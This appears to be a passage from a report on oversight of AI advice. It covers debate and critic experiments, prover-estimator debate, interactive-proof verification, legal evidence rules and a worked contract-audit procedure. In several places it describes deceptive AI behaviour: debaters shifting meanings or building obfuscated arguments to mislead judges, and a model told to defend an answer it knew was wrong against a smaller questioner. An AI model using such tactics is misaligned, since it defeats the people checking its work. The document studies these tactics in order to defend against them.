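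It's plausible that confidence was useful, though. After the debate, 61.3% of the people who judged alone or before a discussion were right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% right to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The juries in the colon cancer experiment gained more from deliberating, perhaps because a lawyer's questions had given them specific flaws to discuss.

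### Weaker AI models as judges

Developers can't have people judge every answer during training, so they would like weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, and most gained little or nothing from the debates.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
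| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The stronger judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate could improve their accuracy only a little. The small models had more room to improve but were bad at judging. Gemma chose the true statement 68% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27% when it came second, so its choices depended largely on the order of the arguments.

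Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates no better than panels of three. When the copies discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Discussion did help seven-member panels drawn from several different models, raising their scores from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models.

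### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues changed the set-up to avoid forcing a model to defend a false answer. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic then decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The consultancy version has no critic.

The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that a computer can mark, with five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, effectively on a scale from 0 to 100. The critic raised that score by 14 to 16 points for three of the pairs and made almost no difference for the other two. One of the three gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions.

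For a critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge had to check what it wrote. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic joined, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Levett and Kovera's jurors seem to have done something similar, hearing that an expert disagreed without using the expert's reasons to assess the research. This explanation needs more testing because it is based on only five pairs of models.

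Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt, so one independent criticism was nearly as good as a full debate and took less work. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds also made no significant difference.

For someone taking advice from a model, this suggests asking a second model for a criticism specific enough to check. If the criticism is that a program fails when a list is empty, the user can run it on an empty list, but a criticism that the program is unreliable only gives the user another opinion to judge.

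### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Debaters can also mislead a judge by shifting what their words mean. Suppose a debater calls a heat pump "efficient", at first meaning that it delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity. Later the debater uses this claim to argue that the pump will be cheap to run, which doesn't follow because electricity may cost much more than gas. Each statement sounds reasonable when the judge reads it.

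In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to prevent this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't choose a definition to suit them. The debater might ask, "Does efficient mean cheap to run?" If the copy answers no, the debater can show the judge that the later argument depends on a different meaning. If it answers yes, the original claim needs evidence about prices.

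This resembles a user opening a new session, except that the questions come from another model, which has the subject knowledge to identify which definition needs to be made precise. Neither check can expose a mistake that every copy of the model shares.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano also described a harder problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. Every step looks plausible, one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but must name a faulty step for the judge to examine, and a guess has a 1% chance of being right.

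The opponent could insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same of a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge could not tell the two situations apart. The magistrate in *R v JP* left the defence in a similar position when he gave weight to the fact that nobody had shown a mistake in the fingerprint match.

For example, quick tests can prove that a very large number is not prime without finding a divisor. A debater could claim that the number is prime, split the possible divisors into a million ranges, and assert that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these million claims is false, but finding it could take far too long. The premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell fails here, because the debater can make the argument without knowing where it goes wrong.

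In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

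This lets the estimator express doubt about an argument without knowing which step is wrong. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

The same could happen to a sound argument of 100 steps. The estimator could again give each step 98%, and the prover would struggle to show that any one step is certain rather than very likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that an honest debater can win without far more computation than its opponent only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A conclusion that rests on several independent pieces of evidence may meet this condition, but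 a long chain in which every step must hold usually won't.

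## How can people check an answer they could not have produced?

A person questioning a single model can borrow an idea from prover-estimator debate and ask for details simple enough to check without expert help. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a weak questioner can safely learn this way from a far more powerful respondent.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind woman owns two socks that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds up one in each hand, puts both behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. The friend can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

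She still can't see the colours, but ten correct answers give her good reason to believe the friend. She checks only whether the answers match her secret coin tosses, so confidence and fluency don't help a friend who is bluffing.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) called this kind of exchange an interactive proof in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only fairly quick calculations. The verifier has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses, but not the prover.

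*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical version of the sock test. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier picks one network at random, relabels its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. A powerful enough prover always answers correctly if the structures differ, but has to guess if they are the same.

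An interactive proof needs two properties. Soundness means the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness means the verifier usually accepts a true claim if the prover is honest. A verifier who rejects everything has perfect soundness, and one who accepts everything has perfect completeness, so neither property is useful alone. Together they guarantee sensitivity, meaning that the verifier accepts true claims more often than false ones. If a verifier accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the two acceptance rates differ by at least 85 percentage points.

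### A person as the verifier

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a person the verifier and a language model the prover. In its main example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Every session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no speaker or room may be booked for two sessions at once.

Before asking anything, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The schedule, the list and the availability records then stay fixed. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. This is a local check, which tests one small part of an answer and doesn't require the questioner to trust the model. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check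 fails, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

The organiser rejects the schedule if it fails a single check. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The number of rounds is limited because people get tired. If the rounds run out first, the organiser rejects the claim for lack of evidence, though it may still be true.

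The value of a pass depends on how easily a false claim could have passed too. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which every bungled check passes. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*r*. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level *δ*, the reviewer accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*. For a limit of 5%, that threshold is 20.

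Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence for the claim, and five passes are enough to increase it more than 20-fold. If the reviewer does only 90% of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.82. Five passes then increase it 19.9-fold, so the reviewer needs a sixth.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns soundness. Whatever strategy the model uses,

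Pr(accepting a false claim) ≤ *δ*

The proof treats the evidence for a false claim like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. Someone who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The same limit applies to the evidence, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

The second theorem concerns completeness. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest model gives a usable answer in a round, and *K* the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold. Then

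Pr(accepting a true claim) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, with *k* = *K*

If the model gives a usable answer 99% of the time and the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly, the reviewer is only guaranteed a 50% chance of accepting a true claim after six rounds. The actual chance could be higher, since the claim may still pass a check that the reviewer does incorrectly.

Models can easily fail to prove a true claim. Shu and colleagues gave ten models 100 tasks, each of which required proving a true claim to a strict computer verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 62 on average, including about 21 of the 40 that required answering a verifier's questions or challenges. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but still failed. Newer models may do better, but a model's failure to support a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false.

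Both theorems take *q*, *a* and *c* as given, and somebody has to justify those numbers for each kind of task. The limits have to hold after any conversation, including one in which a model presents accurate records in a confusing way, so an average success rate isn't enough.

The soundness guarantee also covers only one claim. Suppose a user lets the model revise its answer and starts a new review whenever a check fails. If 20 wrong answers each have an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will be accepted.

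### Twenty requirements and one mistake

Suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 95% of the time. The chance that *n* independent random checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at the 59th check (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). An organiser who works down the list will find the conflict within 20 checks.

Random checks are inefficient here because they test some requirements several times and can miss others. In 59 draws, on average about one of the 20 requirements never comes up.

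Longer lists of requirements make this worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passes to reach the 5% threshold for a schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser has time for only 20 passes, the procedure meets the limit on false acceptance by rejecting every schedule, good or bad, which is an extreme case of general scepticism.

Sampling works better when a wrong answer contains many mistakes. If the schedule broke five of its 20 requirements, 11 random checks would miss all five only about 4% of the time. But the organiser can't assume that a wrong schedule has many mistakes, because a single conflict makes the claim false.

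### Checking a matrix product

A random check is much more likely to catch a mistake that affects the answers to many possible questions. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two large matrices, A and B, takes a lot of arithmetic, but if a model supplies the result, C, a reviewer can check it without repeating the whole calculation.

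The reviewer makes a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B, and multiplies the result by A. The reviewer then multiplies the original list by C. If C is the true product, the two answers always match. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model writes 51 instead of 50.

| Random list | Multiplied by B, then A | Multiplied by the model's C | Mistake found? |
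|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | No |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Yes |

Half the lists expose a single wrong entry in a matrix of any size, because each list has a 50% chance of including that entry's column. The effects of several wrong entries can cancel out, but for no more than half the lists. A wrong product therefore passes five rounds at most 1/2⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

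Five rounds take 11,700 additions and multiplications for 20-by-20 matrices, compared with 15,600 for computing the product directly. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they take about one sixty-seventh of the work. The schedule has no such shortcut, because a conflict between Lee's two sessions shows up only when someone checks that pair.

People can also use software to check a difficult answer exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone who could never have found the proof can then rely on the result, provided the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

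### Why more checks can make things worse

Each extra check makes a reviewer more likely to catch a false claim, but it also makes a tired reviewer more likely to reject a true one. For example, a reviewer of the 20-requirement schedule could recognise every conflict but misread 1% of the sound entries and reject the schedule by mistake.

| Checks | Sound schedules accepted | Flawed schedules accepted | Gap |
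|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 90.4% | 54.1% | 36.3 points |
| 40 random | 66.9% | 8.6% | 58.3 points |
| 59 random | 55.3% | 2.7% | 52.6 points |
| 100 random | 36.6% | 0.2% | 36.4 points |
| Each of the 20 once | 81.8% | 0% | 81.8 points |

More questioning improves the reviewer's ability to tell flawed schedules from sound ones up to about 35 random checks. Beyond that, extra checks increase the share of sound schedules rejected more than the share of flawed schedules caught. At 100 checks, the gap between those two shares is about the same as at ten, and the reviewer rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound schedules.

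The table assumes that the reviewer stays equally careful throughout. Zhang and colleagues also model a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort, so a longer review leaves less attention for each check. In their example with 20-by-20 matrices, the reviewer may accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of correct ones. Only a five-round review is guaranteed to meet both limits. With four rounds, the reviewer could accept 6.5% of wrong products, and with six or more, the reviewer could reject over 10% of correct ones.

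Under the same assumptions, multiplying the matrices directly fails to meet the 5% limit, because the reviewer is more likely to make a mistake in one long task than in several short ones. But Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for how demanding each task is. When they halve the figure for direct multiplication, that method also meets both limits. So splitting up a review helps only if the pieces are much easier to check.

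### Why clarification is not evidence

Suppose the organiser asks the model why it put Lee on the panel. A fluent model can give a sensible reason whether or not the panel clashes with the keynote. A false claim therefore passes this question every time, so *q* equals 1. Passing multiplies the evidence by 1, which leaves the claim no more likely to be true than before. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a request for clarification still uses up a round.

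Clarification can still help by showing the organiser where to look. If the answer mentions that Lee is busy that morning, the organiser can compare the two sessions with the records. That comparison is a real check because it would fail if there were a conflict.

Passing a check chosen this way is harder to interpret than passing a random one. The model's answers may have drawn attention to sound entries, so the organiser can't say how likely a flawed schedule was to pass. A conflict found this way still proves the schedule is flawed. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing such questions with random checks and counting only the evidence that the random ones guarantee. This is safe but slow, since the schedule with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passes if only one round in five is random.

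For the same reason, a written justification may do little to help a careful reader judge an answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems, half of which were wrong. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

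Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to test ways of making the justifications more useful. Adding information from outside the original answer helped, but rewording the justifications didn't. The added information could be, for example, inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at a maths problem or the results of a fact-check.

### When one model questions another

Nobody has yet tested Zhang and colleagues' protocol on people. Their simulations had no human participants and used a looser procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). In that procedure, one model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.

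The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set.

| Questions | Answering model and questioner | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
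| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

Haiku accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the first set of questions, but on the second it accepted wrong answers slightly more often. It may not have known enough to find the weak points. A person questioning a model about an unfamiliar subject could fail in the same way, and nothing in the conversation would show it.

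In another test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew was wrong. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such answers, and 18 of 198 when the instructions also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model. These rates are fairly low, but they cover only two ways of cheating, whereas the soundness theorem has to hold against every possible one. The theorem also doesn't apply to these conversations, because Haiku ran no fixed checks, had no threshold, and accepted an answer when the argument seemed good enough.

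### Can people carry out local checks?

The closest evidence on people comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), in which 125 undergraduates checked worked solutions to school maths problems. Some students read the solutions as ordinary text, while others used interactive displays that separated the steps and kept the figures from the problem in view. Students who read the text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for those who used the displays.

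Those scores are a poor measure of sensitivity because nine of every ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The students also had to identify the wrong step, which is a more useful test because they couldn't pass it by rejecting everything. They found the step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the best display, a diagram of how the steps connect. The displays therefore seem to have made checking easier, but the study included too few correct solutions to show much about how often people reject sound work.

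These students could also have solved the problems themselves. Someone checking an answer they couldn't have produced may understand each step less well, and may not know whether the steps cover everything that matters.

### Judgements that don't divide

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this harder situation using factored evaluation, in which each person judges only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against them. Other participants each saw a single step, without the full review, and rated how likely it was to hold. If they found any step too weak, the procedure rejected the whole claim.

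The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging the steps helped, but people disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. With the settings that worked best in hindsight, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With another reasonable choice of settings, it accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones.

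In eight of those nine mistakes, people overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were true, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. People could not find the mistake by checking any single quotation, because it was in how the points were combined.

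Some true claims failed because their evidence couldn't be split into separate pieces. For example, a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without any single sentence showing it. Ought suggested that larger arguments with more steps might capture such evidence, but did not test this.

Many decisions in medicine, law and business have the same difficulty. A patient can check that a recommended dose matches the official guidance, but can't determine whether an operation is worth the risk by adding up such checks. A client can confirm that a cited case exists and that the model described it correctly, but still not know how a judge will weigh it. The consultants who questioned GPT-4 about three clothing brands could check a growth figure against the spreadsheet, but the recommendation also depended on how much weight to give the interviews.

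Checking individual details is still useful in these cases, mainly for finding reasons to reject advice. If the model has the dose wrong, the patient has good reason to distrust the rest of its reasoning, but a correct dose shows only that one part of the advice is sound, and the patient still has to decide about the operation.

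## How should a procedure for challenging AI advice be built and tested?

A challenge procedure is a fixed set of steps by which a person tests AI advice before acting on it. The experiments and trials so far suggest eight steps, in this order:

1. Screen the system for the task, because questioning can't rescue a system that is bad at it.
2. Obtain the prompts and sources, because they date from before anyone challenged the advice.
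3. Record your own view first, because a fluent answer makes it hard to know what you would have thought without it.
4. Fix what would count as failure, because a reviewer can otherwise explain away any mistake.
5. Ask for checkable particulars, because a wrong answer can come with a good explanation.
6. Verify them outside the conversation, because inside it the model can simply repeat its mistake.
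7. Bring in an independent critic, because a reviewer can't check something that nobody has mentioned.
8. Decide by a rule set beforehand, because the more persuasive or less tired party may otherwise win.

To see how they fit together, imagine a company is about to hire a payroll supplier. A purchasing manager has had a language model audit the 40 contract terms that the company's data policy covers, and reports that 38 comply and two don't. The compliance officer, who isn't a lawyer, must decide whether to rely on the audit, which discusses contract law more fluently than she can.

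### Screening the system

American judges screen experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has also stated that the side calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which meant letting the expert testify and leaving the jury to decide how much the weaknesses mattered.

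The compliance officer avoids the same mistake by running a test before she reads the audit, rather than hoping to notice the audit's weaknesses as she reads. She gives the system 40 terms from old contracts that the company's lawyers have already reviewed, 20 sound and 20 faulty. It clears 19 of the sound terms and wrongly clears 3 of the faulty ones.

That makes the audit accurate enough to be worth checking, but not accurate enough to rely on unchecked. With only 20 faulty terms in the test, the observed miss rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. If the new contract contains four faulty terms, the system would miss 0.6 of them on average at the 15% rate. If it had wrongly cleared 12 of the 20, she could have stopped there and sent the contract to a lawyer.

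### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering an AI system's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Proskauer, the version published in August 2025 required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

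The Advisory Committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that the rule could make it harder to use surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others feared that parties would need expensive technical experts, which would favour the richer side.

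Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some other critics said this might happen because a rule setting out when AI output is admissible without an expert could become a standard route for admitting it.

The Justice Department called the problem speculative and said judges already had the powers they needed, but a federal public defender replied that defence lawyers were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents and an AI tool that uses the copied data to infer who knows whom. A plain copy may need no expert, but the inference replaces work an expert would normally do.

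The same distinction applies to the contract audit. Finding the clause on data breaches is a kind of copying, and anyone can check the result against the contract. Deciding whether the clause satisfies the policy takes judgement, which is the ability the officer needs to screen.

The committee then redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. Under the new draft, the side offering the output would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The committee considered a stricter version that required an expert at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine someone, but preferred the more flexible one.

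Validation testing seems a better choice than questioning if the aim is accuracy. The fingerprint examiner in *R v JP* was available for three days of questioning, and the court still didn't learn how often he made mistakes. A good validation test would have given the court an error rate.

Proskauer says the Standing Committee, which supervises the rule-making, decided in June 2026 not to advance the rule. According to the official records, the decision came a month earlier, when the Advisory Committee chose on 7 May to hold the new draft for further study. U.S. Courts (2026) lists the draft only as an information item from the June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

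The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Treating a model's statement as hearsay

Another solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, is to extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Courts already restrict hearsay, which roughly means repeating in court what someone said elsewhere to prove that it is true. Bellin pointed out that a police officer might testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Under his proposal, the officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied.

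The existing exceptions cover statements that courts consider trustworthy for some other reason, such as routine business records. Bellin argues that this framework suits AI surprisingly well because it would admit some AI statements and exclude others. One difficulty is that the exceptions were developed for statements made by people. A company keeps accurate accounts partly because it needs them to run the business, but a model doesn't depend on getting a contract term right. A court would need another reason to trust the output, probably the results of validation tests.

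The idea is also useful outside court. If the compliance officer writes in her report that "the AI found 38 terms compliant", she is asking the board to trust a statement it can't question. If she instead gave the clause and the policy rule for each term, the board wouldn't need to trust the model.

### Obtaining the prompts and sources

Before reading the audit, the officer asks the manager for everything that went into it. The prompt was "Confirm that this contract meets our data policy so we can sign on Friday." The manager had also uploaded last year's policy and left out Schedule 2, which specifies where the supplier will store the data.

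She can see what is wrong without legal training. The prompt shows which answer someone wanted, as the ChatGPT logs did in the 3M case. She has the audit rerun with a neutral prompt, the current policy and the full contract, and records all three along with the model version. This time the system clears 35 terms and flags five.

The revised note to Rule 707 would have judges look at similar records and consider what the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side has received the kind of information a human expert would disclose.

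### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act instead focuses on the person who oversees a system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that this person can understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

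For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

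An audit of a payroll contract probably isn't on the high-risk list, so the compliance officer would have no duty to follow Article 14. The article also wouldn't help her much in deciding how to review the audit, because it describes what overseers should be able to do, but not the steps they should take. One of those abilities is staying aware of automation bias, which may not be enough to prevent it.

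### Recording a view before reading the answer

Psychologists have tested methods, called cognitive forcing, that are meant to make people think before they accept AI advice. In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people decided how to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

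Some people had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, others had to wait for it or ask for it, and others received it with an explanation. Making people decide first, wait or ask reduced how often they followed wrong advice. But people liked the most effective methods least. The methods also mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard, a trait that also helped mock jurors notice a missing control group.

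More recent work suggests that making people more careful doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried warning people about relying on the model, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving readers to work out the final answer from the advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, because people became more sceptical in general and turned down good advice too.

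Paying people for correct answers doesn't fully protect them from bad AI advice either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Many of them could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly made right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. In a later experiment, people were paid for each correct answer and told how they had done. They did better overall, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate.

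Recording a view first is still worthwhile because it shows the reviewer where to look. In the earlier example of a user who challenged the answers that seemed wrong, the user's doubt identified mistakes better than the model's retractions did. But a person can't use that doubt if the audit has already dispelled it.

The compliance officer chooses the ten terms where a mistake would do the most harm and marks each one "complies", "doesn't comply" or "not sure". This takes about 50 minutes. Term 22 limits what the supplier must pay if it loses staff data. She writes "not sure, seems low" and then reads the audit, which has cleared the term.

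### Deciding what would count as failure

Next, she writes down what would make her stop relying on the audit. A cleared term that breaks the policy or a quotation that isn't in the contract counts as a serious error, but clumsy wording does not.

| Serious errors found | What she will do |
|---|---|
| None | Rely on the audit for the cleared terms |
| One | Ask a lawyer to review every cleared term of the same kind |
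| Two or more | Ask a lawyer to review the whole contract |

She sends the lawyer any term she can't check, along with the five that the audit flagged. Without this rule, she would treat a wrong answer she couldn't check the same as a correct one.

These thresholds are a judgement about cost, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. But she needs to set them before she knows the result, because if she finds a mistake the day before signing, she will have a strong incentive to decide it is small.

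### Questions for the model and for its developer

*How to cross-examine forensic scientists* (Edmond, Martire and colleagues, 2014), the guide that helped the defence in *R v JP*, contains sample questions for lawyers on whether a method works, who has tested it, and how well the particular witness uses it. Most of these questions adapt easily to an AI system, but a model can usefully answer only some of them.

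| Question for a forensic expert | Version for the contract audit | Where to get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which written standard did you use, and did you follow it? | Which policy rule did you apply to each term, and which words in the contract satisfy it? | The model, with the documents as a check |
| Might another analyst using your technique reach a different answer? | Does the system reach the same verdict in a new session? | Repeated runs |
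| Has anyone tested you when the correct answer was known? | How did the system do on terms our lawyers had already reviewed? | The company's screening test |
| How do we know you perform better than a lay person? | Does the system find faulty terms that a compliance officer would miss? | The developer, or a test by the company |
| Which studies validated your technique, and did you use it the same way here? | On what kinds of contract, and under which country's law, has anyone tested the system? | The developer |

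The officer could type all five questions into the chat and get a fluent reply to each. But a model usually has no record of how often it has been wrong about contracts, so its answer to the third question would be of little use. Law professor Andrea Roth makes a related point about courts in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*. She argues that evidence law gives people too few ways to examine information, such as machine output, whose flaws cross-examination can't expose.

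Developers also have an interest in the answers, so it is better to ask them for studies than for assurances. The note to Rule 707 suggests asking whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether they had proper access to it. A small company may get no reply, and then its own screening test is the best evidence it has.

Edmond and colleagues also warn lawyers about replies that avoid the question. An expert with an untested method may talk about years of experience, earlier trials or colleagues who agree, and may ask whether the lawyer is accusing them of making things up. None of this shows that the method works. A model's version might be "I carefully reviewed all 40 terms" or "this is standard market practice". The developer can't show that the model's method works by pointing to thousands of earlier audits either, because a faulty term may cause no trouble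 until something goes wrong.

For each term, the officer therefore asks the model only for the clause number, the exact words, the policy rule, and any other clause that changes the effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this approach. In its experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model, but participants relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources.

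### Checking, criticism and a decision

She then closes the chat and opens the contract. Checking all 35 cleared terms at three minutes each takes an hour and 45 minutes. Checking a sample would be quicker but could easily miss one or two faulty terms.

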